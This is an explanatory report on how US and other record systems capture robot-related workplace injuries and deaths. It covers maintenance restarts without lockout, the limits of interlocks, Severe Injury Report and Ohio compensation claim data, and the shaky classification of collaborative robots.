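# What workplace robot injury records reveal about failure modes of autonomous machines

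## What counts as a robot accident, and who records it?

People have been hurt around factory robots, driverless warehouse vehicles, self-driving cars and surgeon-controlled robotic arms, but nobody in the United States keeps a single register of these accidents. A death in a factory, a crash on a public road and a burn from a surgical instrument are reported to different agencies under different rules. Each agency collects records for its own purpose, such as counting deaths, paying claims or finding defective products.

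Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, describes a death that some US records would include and others would not. A worker was trying to remove debris from a laser-guided forklift, a driverless truck that moves loads around a site, when it started up again and crushed the worker. If this happened today, the death would enter the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI), the US count of deaths from injuries at work, and could lead to a workers' compensation claim. The employer would have to report it to the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), as a fatality. It would therefore not appear in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports (SIRs), which cover amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research institute, or one of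 its state partners might investigate, as a state partner did in this case. The death would not be reported to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), because its crash reporting order covers only publicly accessible roads. Nor would it appear in MAUDE, the Food and Drug Administration's public database of medical device reports.

Which systems record an accident depends on the injury. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) mentions a worker who reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch. The wheel moved and ran over his hand, and the accident led to a compensation claim. Under today's rules, it would also lead to a Severe Injury Report, but only if he lost part of the hand or was admitted to hospital. If the wheel had stopped just before reaching his hand, probably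 none of these systems would have recorded the incident.

### No agreed definition

To find robot deaths in CFOI, Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches one by one. The search was necessary because robots have no clear, agreed definition and the census had no cause-of-injury code reserved for them. Surgical robots, for example, shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment.

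That reading required rules about which deaths to count. A death counted if a robot arm knocked the worker into a second machine, even if the second machine was the immediate cause. A fatal fall from a height during maintenance on a robot also counted. A death did not count if the description mentioned robots only as part of the worker's usual duties and the worker died of something else.

Suresh and colleagues faced the same problem with Ohio's claims. Their keyword search found 2,399 candidates. Three reviewers rated each one on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not", and 1,076 remained, fewer than half. These include strains from lifting robot parts, or from loading and unloading parts during routine work with a robot. A "robot-related" claim may therefore involve a worker who hurt their back while the robot was working properly. Such claims are useful for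 studying how robot work affects people, but they aren't evidence of a malfunction.

Official definitions differ just as much. NIOSH's *Robotics in the Workplace* describes robots as machines or automated technologies that can perform a series of actions, and its examples include drones and powered exoskeletons (motorised frames that a worker wears). Read literally, this description would include a dishwasher. OSHA's chapter for its inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, defines an industrial robot much more narrowly, as a reprogrammable, multifunctional manipulator that moves material, parts or tools through variable programmed motions. Any total of "robot accidents" depends heavily on which definition its compiler used.

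### How much each machine decides

The machines in these records also differ in autonomy, meaning the extent to which the controller, rather than a person, selects the next movement.

A teleoperated surgical robot decides the least. Its instruments follow a surgeon's hand movements at a console, so the surgeon chooses where they go.

An industrial robot, meaning a programmable arm or gantry that moves parts or tools in a factory, is more autonomous, since nobody steers it while it runs. Typically, a programmer first moves the arm from point to point with a handheld control called a teach pendant, and the controller stores the positions for the robot to repeat. Murashov and colleagues, writing when 2014 sales figures were recent, described most industrial robots as unaware of their surroundings. A robot that repeats stored positions can still surprise people. OSHA points out that one program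 may call up another with a different speed or position, and that some movements happen so rarely that workers do not expect them. In those cases the robot is following a program whose contents the worker does not know.

"Collaborative" properly describes a task, not a robot arm. In a collaborative application, the task is designed so that a person may share the robot's space while it moves, and the robot is often called a cobot. Engineers can do this in several ways. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect an approaching person, and the robot slows down, then stops before contact. With power and force limiting, contact may happen, but the robot's force and pressure must stay below the level that would injure someone. With hand guiding, the robot carries the weight while the worker directs the motion. A cobot may therefore slow or stop automatically, but it does so at thresholds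 set by engineers. These measures don't make the whole application harmless, because even a robot that lifts only three kilograms can do dangerous work.

Mobile robots, the driverless vehicles used inside workplaces, vary widely in autonomy. Some guided vehicles follow a fixed path, while newer ones find their own way to a destination and steer around obstacles.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) adopts the engineering society SAE's formal scale for road vehicles. A Level 2 system, or driver assistance, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), which perform the whole driving task. A Level 3 system does this only in some circumstances, and a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such human within its set conditions, and a Level 5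 system could drive anywhere. ADS vehicles are the most independent machines in the records. A test car counts as one even with a safety driver on board.

Learned robots, whose actions come wholly or partly from a model trained on data, have no single place on this scale. The scale measures how much a machine decides, regardless of whether people wrote its decision rules or it learned them from data. A warehouse arm, for example, may use a trained model only to choose where to grip a box. NHTSA's levels depend on who does the driving, so a car with hand-written rules and a car with a trained model can be at the same level.

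Most machines in the older records have little autonomy. Layne judged that most of the deaths up to 2017 involved traditional industrial robots, and the surgical filings largely concern machines under a surgeon's control. These records are therefore only partly about autonomy. Many of the accidents involve a powerful machine running a fixed program while a person is within its reach.

### Guards, interlocks and lockout

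Factories have traditionally dealt with that danger by keeping people and moving robots apart. A guard is a fence or other barrier around the robot. An interlocked guard has a gate wired to the controls, so that opening it stops the machine. Light curtains, pressure-sensitive mats and laser scanners detect a person without a physical barrier. An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that a person must reach and press. All of these halt movement, but none guarantees that the energy stays off. In one common kind of stop, the motors keep their power, and the robot may resume by itself once its sensors find the space empty. Lockout is stronger. Before anyone enters or services the machine, a worker cuts its energy and physically locks it off so that nobody else can switch it back on.

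Two accidents in OSHA's chapter show the difference. In one, a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. In the other, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. With the reflector clean, the sensor signalled the robot to continue, and the robot struck the worker although nobody had pressed a start button.

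Some jobs, such as programming, need the power on. For these, the robot runs in manual mode at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and the worker holds a three-position switch called an enabling device. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the worker lets go or squeezes too hard.

### Who files what

The main US record systems work as follows.

| Record | Who supplies it | What triggers it | Deadline | Can the public read a narrative? |
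|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFOI | Nobody files; federal and state staff gather documents | A death to which a traumatic injury at work contributed | None; the count is annual | No; researchers need restricted access |
| SIR | The employer | An amputation, loss of an eye or inpatient hospital admission | 24 hours | Yes, usually a few sentences |
| Workers' compensation claim | The injured worker, or someone acting for the worker | An injury that needs medical care or time off work | State law sets it | No; researchers work by agreement with the insurer |
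| NIOSH fatality investigation | NIOSH or state investigators | A death that the programme takes up | None | Yes, a full report |
| Standing General Order (SGO) | Vehicle companies that NHTSA has named | A crash above a set severity, with an ADS or Level 2 system in use within the 30 seconds before it | Five days for serious crashes; the 15th of the next month for lesser ADS crashes | Yes, unless the company claims confidentiality |
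| MAUDE | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report; clinicians and patients may | A death or serious injury that a device may have caused; for manufacturers and importers, also certain malfunctions | 30 days for manufacturers, or five working days in urgent cases; 10 working days for hospitals | Yes, with some details removed |

CFOI is unusual in combining several parties' accounts of each death. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, staff build each case from sources such as death certificates, compensation reports and media reports. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) put the average at about four documents per death. The census also covers the self-employed and others outside OSHA's jurisdiction. It leaves out heart attacks and strokes unless an injury contributed to the death. NIOSH receives the research files under an agreement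 with the Bureau, which allowed Layne to read the narratives.

Only employers file Severe Injury Reports. OSHA's *Severe Injury Report*, which reviews 2015 to 2021, says they can do so by telephone, online or in person. A hospital admission counts only if it happens within 24 hours of the incident.

Compensation claims also cover much less severe injuries, including those that needed a doctor but little or no time off. Suresh and colleagues studied claims from Ohio's state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of the state's workers. The insurer separates "medical-only" claims from "lost-time" claims, in which the worker is off for eight days or more. Each claim includes diagnosis codes, the worker's occupation, costs and a narrative of one to three sentences.

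The SGO exists to help NHTSA find safety defects. A company has five days to report a crash in which someone dies or is taken to a hospital, an air bag deploys, or any vehicle involved strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS vehicle, a tow-away also triggers the five-day deadline. Less serious ADS crashes go into the monthly reports if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the ADS vehicle did the striking. The duty to report begins when the company receives notice of a crash, whether or not it has verified the facts. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the rules are stricter for ADS vehicles because they are more highly automated and some have no driver. In May 2026, NHTSA kept the order in its current form (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management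 and Budget*, 2026).

Other countries collect their own records. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, combines national data on workplace deaths and on accidents that keep a worker off for more than three days. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* drew on 369 accidents reported in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, with details such as the injured body part and the work procedure. Research is scarce everywhere, and Suresh and colleagues list only seven studies of robot deaths and injuries since 1987, across the United States, Germany, Japan, Sweden, South Korea and Finland.

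### Surveillance and investigation

Five of the six systems in the table are surveillance records, which gather many cases but few facts about each. With enough cases, a researcher can see that one kind of accident keeps happening, or that it happens mostly during one kind of task, but the entries are often too short to explain why. Sanders and colleagues, in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, reviewed the narratives in Severe Injury Reports and concluded that they need more structure and detail. A typical narrative might record that a robot crushed a worker's finger but not whether the cell had an interlocked gate, or whether the gate worked.

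NIOSH's fatality investigations, by contrast, cover few cases in detail. The institute's first investigation of a robot death, in 1984, concerned a worker who had entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power or locking out the system. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, devoted eleven journal pages to a single death and recommendations for preventing similar ones. That is enough to reconstruct what the worker was doing and which safeguard was missing, but one death cannot show how many other plants lack the same safeguard. The investigated deaths are also not a random sample, so tallying their causes would not reliably show how common each one is.

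One kind of record often leads to the other. OSHA inspected about a third of the workplaces that sent in Severe Injury Reports between 2015 and 2021, and in some other cases asked the employer to investigate and share the findings. NHTSA similarly uses its crash reports as an early warning. They contain enough basic information for the agency to pick out the crashes it should examine more closely.

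## How do industrial robots kill workers?

An industrial robot usually kills a worker by hitting them or crushing them against something solid, and most of these deaths happen during maintenance. Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries (CFOI) between 1992 and 2017, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker. The other nine deaths either happened differently or were described in too little detail to classify.

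Thirty-two of the deaths happened in manufacturing, including 12 at companies that make transport equipment. Ohio and Michigan had six deaths each. Layne attributes this clustering largely to the car industry, which was the first to bring robots into American factories, so it mostly reflects where the robots were. Die-casting and injection-moulding robots, which work alongside machines that form metal and plastic parts, accounted for six deaths, more than any other type of robot.

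These numbers are small compared with all workplace deaths. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, cites a search of OSHA's incident reports that found 27 robot-related deaths from 1984 to 2013, and notes that 4,585 US workers died of work injuries in 2013 alone. Layne's count is higher over a shorter period, probably in part because CFOI draws on more sources than OSHA's reports.

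Deaths have continued since 2017. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" show 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024, nine of them fatal. The titles of three fatal entries clearly attribute the death to a robot: a robot arm, a spot-welding robot and a robotic palletiser (a machine that stacks goods on pallets). One of the other six workers died of natural causes, and some of the remaining titles do not make the robot's role clear.

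### Is maintenance becoming more dangerous?

Twenty-four of Layne's 41 descriptions mention maintenance on the robot. Seventeen of those specify the task, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are mostly short jobs that come up during production, when nobody has scheduled a shutdown.

CFOI's standard codes alone would have hidden much of this. Only 11 deaths carry the code for a worker caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning. A death during the same work would get a different code if the robot struck the worker.

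Maintenance comes up much more often in the later descriptions, in 73% of them compared with 42% of the earlier ones.

| | 1992–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 19 | 22 |
| Descriptions that mention maintenance | 8 (42%) | 16 (73%) |
| Descriptions that give the type of robot | 10 (53%) | 20 (91%) |

This could mean that maintenance was causing a larger share of the deaths, but the descriptions also became more detailed. CFOI staff had limited space for text in the early years and much more from 2011. Layne suggests that they also got better at collecting details, and that safety professionals were paying more attention to robots.

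The last row of the table offers a rough check on whether the increase in maintenance deaths is real. Every robot has a type, so whether a description includes it depends only on how complete the description is. Mentions of the type doubled between the two periods, and so did mentions of maintenance. If the descriptions omitted maintenance as often as they omitted the type, the true share of maintenance deaths would be about 80% in both periods. Layne does not make this calculation, and the assumption behind it may be wrong, but more complete descriptions could account for the whole increase. The count of 24 maintenance deaths is also a minimum, because some of the shorter descriptions probably left maintenance out.

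### From a stopped line to a moving robot

Many of the maintenance deaths follow a similar sequence:

1. A fault stops the line. It may be as minor as a part out of place or a dirty sensor.
2. Someone goes in to fix it without lockout. The robot is still, but it has power, and its controller is waiting for a signal to continue.
3. The signal arrives. A sensor clears, a colleague presses reset, or the worker sets the robot off by accident.
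4. The robot resumes its program with the worker in its path. The program is correct for production, but it makes no allowance for someone being there.

The second step is easy to get wrong because a waiting robot can look just like one that is switched off.

Industrial robots can kill workers by restarting while someone is inside their station. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, died this way in Alabama in June 2016 at Ajin USA, which stamps metal car parts. According to ISHN's *Temp worker crushed to death by robot*, the assembly line stopped, and she and three colleagues entered a robotic station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. What triggered the restart is unclear. Claims Journal's *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (2016) reports that OSHA announced 23 violations, including a lack of procedures to stop machinery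 from starting up during maintenance.

Sometimes the repair itself restarts the machine. MN FACE's *Worker Dies After Being Crushed By A Soft Drink Palletizer Lift* (1996), a report from Minnesota's fatality investigation programme, describes a death involving an automatic palletiser, which is not a robot arm but had similar controls. The machine shut down whenever something blocked one of its light beams. SafetyNow's *Automated palletizer crushes worker* appears to describe the same death. The worker left the machine in automatic mode, removed some safety chains and climbed to an area under the lift, where he pulled out a ball of cellophane that had been blocking a beam. With the beam clear, the lift dropped to its lowest position and trapped him. Opening an interlocked gate near the lift would have shut the machine down, but removing the chains did not. The company later replaced the chains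 with a second interlocked gate.

An interlock does not protect a worker inside a robot's cage if somebody outside can reset it. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes the death of an 18-year-old worker in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as he went in to clean another sensor. A colleague then reset the machine from the control panel without knowing that he was still inside. The entrance sensors had worked, but they could only detect someone crossing the entrance, not whether that person had come out.

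Almost the same thing happened in South Korea on 21 September 2026, at a plant of Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the food company Ottogi. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) recounts the accident from Ottogi's official disclosure. Two workers went into the area around a palletising robot to check a fault. One came out, assumed the other had too, and pressed reset. The robot arm trapped the second man, a contractor in his forties, against a pallet, and he died four days later.

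According to a slightly different account in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), the fault had already been fixed and the workers had been told to leave, but the man stayed behind to tidy products on the pallet. In both versions, someone restarted the robot without making sure the area was empty. *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026) reports that the labour ministry found no lockout or warning tags in use. The man normally drove a forklift, and investigators were still trying to establish why he was working on the robot.

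Lockout would have stopped this sequence at the third step. If each man had put his own lock on the power supply and kept the key, the reset button would not have worked until both had come out, whether or not the colleague remembered who was inside.

The person inside can also restart the robot. OSHA's *Employee crushed to death by activated robot* describes a 1994 case in which a worker was adjusting a machine for a different size of wheel while holding the robot's controls. He apparently activated the robot as he bent over to check the settings. The robot came in to collect the wheel and crushed him against it.

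### Deaths without a restart

In several of the best-known cases, the robot had been running continuously before it killed the worker. Robert Williams, aged 25, died this way at a Ford plant in Michigan in January 1979, in the first known robot death in the United States. He had climbed to the third level of a storage area where robots fetched parts, and a robot arm struck him. According to Layne, the robot kept working and nobody found him for half an hour.

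Accounts differ on why the worker was there. According to Judge Sullivan's appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, he went in to investigate a malfunction. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, writes that the worker was fetching parts by hand because of a problem with the inventory system. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he went in because the robot was too slow. In all three accounts, he entered a space where machinery was still moving because the automation was not working properly. His family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury ordered the manufacturer to pay them $10 million.

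The die-casting death of July 1984, which led to NIOSH's first robot investigation, also involved a running robot. The robot took a casting out of a machine, dipped it in a tank and placed it in a press, in a 27-step cycle that lasted about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate was supposed to keep people out, but Sanderson and colleagues found that it left gaps of about 81 and 48 centimetres, wide enough to walk through. The operator either went through one of these gaps or climbed past the rail. The back of the robot then pinned him against a steel pole installed to limit erratic movements of the arm.

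The robot stalled against the worker's chest but kept pushing because its programmed movement was incomplete. A colleague heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to check. Rescuers couldn't move the robot with its own teach pendant and had to fetch one from another robot. The worker died five days later.

The worker had 15 years' experience in die casting and had finished a week's robot training about a month earlier. Sanderson and colleagues thought that his behaviour may have been the major factor, since trainers and co-workers had warned him not to enter, but they also criticised the rail and the pole. The pole had been installed as a safety device but created the place where the robot could trap him. According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), neither he nor his co-workers seemed to have recognised the danger. NIOSH then recommended barriers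 with interlocked gates, backed up by motion sensors, light curtains or floor sensors in case someone got past the barriers.

A Nebraska case from June 1999 falls somewhere between cases where a robot restarts and cases where it is already running. At a meat-packing plant, a technician was repairing a conveyor in a larger box-storage system. Nebraska FACE's *Machine Operator Crushed by Robotic Platform* (1999) reports that he had switched off that conveyor but not the rest of the system. The conveyor's switch was beside him, while the switch for the storage carousel and its robotic platform was on the floor below. A 23-year-old operator came up to watch and stepped onto a neighbouring conveyor, apparently to get a better view.

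A bystander's foot broke a light beam. A broken beam signaled to the control system that a box was ready for collection, so the platform, which weighed about 140 kilograms, came down and struck his head. The company had trained its staff in lockout, posted the procedure on the conveyor and enforced its policy of dismissing people who ignored it. These measures did not protect the bystander because the technician had shut off only the part he was working on.

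In January 2001, a gantry robot, which travels along an overhead frame, killed a 29-year-old worker at a Michigan plastics plant. The robot collected parts from an injection-moulding machine about every 50 seconds. Opening the machine's main gate would have stopped the robot, but the worker looked through the closed gate and walked away. About 20 seconds later, a camera recorded him on top of the machine, about 4.5 metres up, with his head in the robot's path. The robot moved to collect the next part and crushed his head against its frame.

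*Mold Setter's Head Struck By a Cycling Single-side Gantry Robot*, a report from Michigan's investigation programme, MIFACE, notes that the company had added the robot only six to eight months before the accident, without a risk assessment. The company had told employees to stay away from that side of the machine but had not fenced off the robot's path. The state safety regulator issued no citations.

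Workers sometimes need to run a robot to check a repair. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a summary of an OSHA record, describes the death of a 63-year-old worker in March 2018. The worker adjusted a sensor in a cell with three robots, then asked the operator to restart them to see whether the problem was fixed. After two normal cycles, the worker entered one robot's area during the third. The robot moved down and pushed the worker's head onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

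Unlike the colleague at Ottogi SF, the operator here restarted the robots on request, and nothing went wrong at first. Lockout protects a worker during the adjustment, but the test afterward needs power. The worker must then either watch from outside the robots' reach or use the slow manual mode with an enabling device. Manual mode may not reproduce a fault that appears only at production speed, so watching from outside is the safer way to check this kind of repair.

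### Robot accidents in other countries

Early Japanese deaths look much like the American ones. Sanderson and colleagues summarise four. One worker switched a robot back on before he was clear of it, and it crushed him against a planing machine. Another died because a colleague started a welding robot that could still reach him. A third man died after climbing over a conveyor to remove a defective part. The fourth, a repairman, climbed a safety fence around a running robot, and the robot pushed him into a grinding machine.

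The repairman may have been Kenji Urada, who died in 1981 after jumping over a fence. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. Posch writes that Urada's colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off.

Of the 36 accidents that injured workers in the Swedish figures, 15 happened during repair, programming or setup and 14 during normal operation, a more even split than among the deaths in Layne's study. Robots presumably spend many more hours in production than in repair, so an hour of repair could still be much more dangerous. Calculating the difference would require figures for those hours.

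Early surveys also suggest that most injured workers were authorised to be near the robot. CDC reports that unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of non-fatal robot injuries in a Japanese survey and 5.1% in a Swedish one. In both countries, the largest share occurred during programming and repair. Higher fences would do little for people whose job takes them inside, who need a reliable way to keep the robot from moving while they are there.

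Later studies cover more accidents but mostly count injuries. In *Safety of interactive robotics*, Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues found 25 severe robot accidents in databases from Finland, where people typically work close to robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 27 to 49 accidents a year in South Korea. Of its 369 accidents, 355 (96%) happened in manufacturing, which used 89% of the country's industrial robots. As in Layne's data, most accidents happened where most of the robots were. Neither total can be compared directly with Layne's 41 deaths, because most robot accidents are not fatal.

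### Did the robots do what they were programmed to do?

In most of the cases that investigators examined closely, the robot was doing what it was programmed to do. The Nebraska platform came to fetch a box. The gantry robot went to collect a part at the usual point in its cycle, and the die-casting robot was completing its programmed movement. The reports give no indication that any robot departed from its program. The failures were in the safeguards, such as a gap in a rail, an unfenced path or a sensor that could not distinguish a foot from a box.

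The evidence that the robot was working correctly is weaker for most of the 41 deaths in Layne's study. Thirty-two of the workers died in contact with a robot moving under its own power, but a robot with a faulty controller can also move under its own power, and Layne did not sort the deaths by whether the robot had malfunctioned.

Some deaths may well have involved real malfunctions. In 1987, a Japanese Labour Ministry official said that industrial robots had killed ten people in nine years. The Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reports that six of them died when robots made unexpected movements, such as turning left instead of right. The official's brief description could fit either a control fault or a robot reaching a part of its program that the worker did not know about.

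Wanda Holbrook, a Michigan factory worker, was inspecting a section of machinery that was not working properly when a robot struck her head and killed her. Khoury's *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker* reports her husband's argument that the robot should never have been able to reach that area, and that several safety systems must have failed. This is one side's case in a legal dispute, but it is a reason not to assume that the robot followed its program in every death.

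Data from the robot's controller could help to settle such questions, but the investigators seem to have had little of it. In Nebraska they relied on site visits, interviews and police reports. The gantry investigators also had video. Neither report mentions controller data, though in both cases the circumstances make the robot's behaviour fairly clear. The Alabama death is harder to explain, because OSHA's statement that the robot "restarted abruptly" would fit a sensor clearing, a person pressing a button or an electrical fault.

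Investigators sometimes cannot determine how a victim entered a robot's cell. BHHC Safety Center's *Warehouse automation robots AGVs and worker interaction safety fatality file* reproduces OSHA's account of a worker who died in March 2004 inside a fenced cell while it was operating. The interlocked gates were closed after the accident. The worker may have climbed the fence or crawled through the conveyor opening, but OSHA could not determine which.

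Workers' motives are even harder to establish. The gantry report suggested that the worker had climbed up to look for tools he had borrowed, but in 2003 MIFACE added a note calling this "only speculation". Layne's one-line summary of the case, published 20 years later, describes him as looking for his tools and omits the caution.

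## What injuries do robots cause short of death, and do collaborative and mobile robots differ?

Most recorded robot injuries are cuts, bruises and strains that keep a worker off the job for a week or less. Severe injuries from robot arms are mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso, while those from mobile robots are mostly leg and foot fractures. The two main US studies do not show whether collaborative robots injure people more or less often than fenced robots, because neither study identifies collaborative robots reliably.

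### Severe injuries

Three non-fatal cases from 2019 in OSHA's accident database illustrate severe robot injuries. A robot struck one worker on the head and caused a concussion. Another worker lost part of a finger in an accident with a robot. In the third case, a robotic arm pinned someone against a heated mould.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* describes 77 robot accidents that Sanders and colleagues found in OSHA's Severe Injury Reports for 2015 to 2022.

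| | Stationary robots | Mobile robots |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 54 | 23 |
| Injuries | 66 | 27 |
| Main injuries | Finger amputations; fractures of the head and torso | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The difference probably comes from where the machines move. A robot arm works at the height of a bench or conveyor, where people have their hands, heads and chests. A warehouse vehicle runs along the floor, so it reaches a person's feet before the rest of the body.

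Finger amputations are prominent partly because employers must report every one, while a deep cut to the same finger must be reported only if the worker is admitted to hospital. Even so, amputations are a minority of severe workplace injuries overall. According to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026), a notice from an association of workplace health specialists, the 9,034 reports for 2024 included 7,327 incidents with hospital admissions and 2,426 amputations. Robot arms therefore seem to amputate fingers more often than the average workplace hazard does.

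Nonfatal robot injuries usually happen when a hand is caught between the robot and something solid. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which draws on an analysis of OSHA data, lists pinching and pinning among the most frequently reported mechanisms of injury with stationary robots. Sanders and colleagues recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities. A sensor may detect a person walking into a cell but miss a hand that reaches in while the rest of the body stays outside. They also recommend that measures taken after contact focus on saving fingers. A robot that stops on contact but keeps the hand trapped may still do serious damage, so making it back away is one useful measure.

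Seventy-seven accidents in about eight years is roughly ten a year, or around one in a thousand of the severe injuries that employers reported in 2024. The true number is higher because the federal database leaves out states that run their own safety programmes. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* reports that the database covers 32 of 54 states and territories. Michigan, where six of the 41 deaths Layne counted happened, is not covered.

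### Everyday injuries

Of the 1,076 robot-related compensation claims that Suresh and colleagues collected in Ohio from 2001 to 2020, 917 (85%) were medical-only. The most common diagnosis was an open wound (328 claims), followed by bruising (304). Fewer than five claims had a diagnosis of amputation. These injuries are generally less serious than those in the Severe Injury Reports because the reports leave out the minor injuries that make up most claims.

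| What happened | Claims | Share of claims | Share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects or equipment | 623 | 58% | 41% | $5,503 |
| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 222 | 21% | 27% | $10,121 |
| Falls, slips and trips | 114 | 11% | 30% | $21,498 |
| Harmful substances or environments | 93 | 9% | 1% | $782 |
| Other or unknown | 24 | 2% | 1% | $4,432 |

Even the contact injuries were not all caused by a moving robot. In 301 claims an object or piece of equipment struck the worker, and in another 144 it caught or squeezed them. But in 165 claims the worker struck the object, for example by standing up and hitting their head on it. In 202 of the 1,076 claims, the reviewers judged that the robot had no power, so it could not have started a programmed movement, though someone could still trip over it or cut themselves on its tool.

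The median claim cost $532, but the 159 lost-time claims made up 15% of all claims and 91% of the $8.3 million total cost. Claims from six workers whose injuries left them permanently unable to do any job cost $4.07 million, about half of the total.

This means that a few expensive claims can distort the cost figures. The average fall cost almost three times as much as the average claim, but five falls in construction cost about $1.27 million, more than half of the total for all 114 falls. Without those five, the average fall would have cost about $10,800, close to the figure for overexertion. The table therefore doesn't show that falls around robots are generally more harmful than blows from them.

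Temporary workers deserve more attention than they get in the industry totals. The researchers classified 158 claims under services, but 98 of these came from workers whom temp agencies had sent to factories. Adding those 98 to the 808 manufacturing claims brings the factory share to 84%. Suresh and colleagues note that temporary workers often know the workplace less well and get too little safety training. Regina Elsea, who died in the Alabama robot station, was also a temporary worker.

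### Did cobots cause three-quarters of the Ohio injuries?

Suresh and colleagues classed 815 of the claims (76%) as collaborative and 34 as autonomous or automatic, and could not classify the other 227. Their abstract describes the 815 as claims that involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications" in a shared workspace. However, the classification is too loose to show that cobots cause most robot injuries.

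Two reviewers categorized each claim from its description, which was one to three sentences long, and a third looked at the claims on which they disagreed. "Collaborative" referred to applications such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding. The paper cites the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 for this definition, but fenced robots ordinarily do these jobs too. Spot welding and material handling were among the first factory uses of robots. If a worker in 2003 had cut a hand while loading parts for a conventional welding robot, the reviewers could have classed the claim as collaborative.

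The paper's classification is uncertain. The same reviewers also recorded whether each robot was in a cage, and they identified 336 as uncaged and 150 as caged but could not tell from the descriptions of the other 590. Even if all 336 uncaged robots were in the collaborative class, the remaining 479 of the 815 collaborative claims involved a robot that was caged or might have been. For more than half of the class, the reviewers had not established that the worker and robot shared an open space.

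The dates are another problem. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that collaborative robots began to spread in industry only after 2011. Ohio's robot claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, so more than half of them probably date from 2001 to 2010. Even if exactly half did, and every claim from 2011 onwards was collaborative, there would still be 277 collaborative claims from 2001 to 2010, when factories had few collaborative robots.

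The autonomous class also seems too small. Most industrial robots repeat a stored program with nobody steering them, so "automatic" should probably cover a large share of the claims. The reviewers seem to have used "collaborative" for any case in which a person was working with the robot, which describes nearly every injury because a robot usually has to be near someone to hurt them.

The 76% figure may still be informative as a description of what people were doing. Many of these claims seem to come from normal production, such as loading parts, welding or moving materials, whereas deaths happen mostly during maintenance. Routine work with robots may cause many small injuries, while the rarer job of going inside the cell causes most of the fatal ones. To find out whether cobots are more dangerous than other robots, researchers would need to know which injuries involved a cobot and how many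 hours people worked with each kind of robot.

### How can a person and a robot share a space?

Cobots are now fairly common in European industry. In a 2024 survey cited by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, 10% of respondents in the sector said their workplace used them. Most cobots do a separate job near a person, such as lifting heavy parts or tightening screws, rather than working on the same object at the same time.

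Besides hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting, engineers can use monitored standstill, in which the robot stops when someone enters the shared space and stays still until they leave. Its power stays on, and the control system checks that it does not move. This is safe only if the system can tell that everyone has left. At Ottogi SF, a colleague restarted the robot without that information.

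Separation monitoring keeps the robot a minimum distance from people. That distance has to allow for the speeds of the person and the robot, the time the robot takes to react and stop, and the error in its sensors. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres in half a second, so a robot that takes half a second to detect a person and stop needs at least that much distance, plus an allowance for its own movement.

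Power and force limiting is the only method that allows contact with a robot moving by itself, so it needs limits on how hard the robot may hit a person. ISO, the international standards body, published these limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain where they came from. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. The limits also draw on earlier German recommendations, which were based on a low risk of minor injury. The specification therefore sets the maximum force and pressure for each part of the body close to the level where pain begins, well below what would break a bone.

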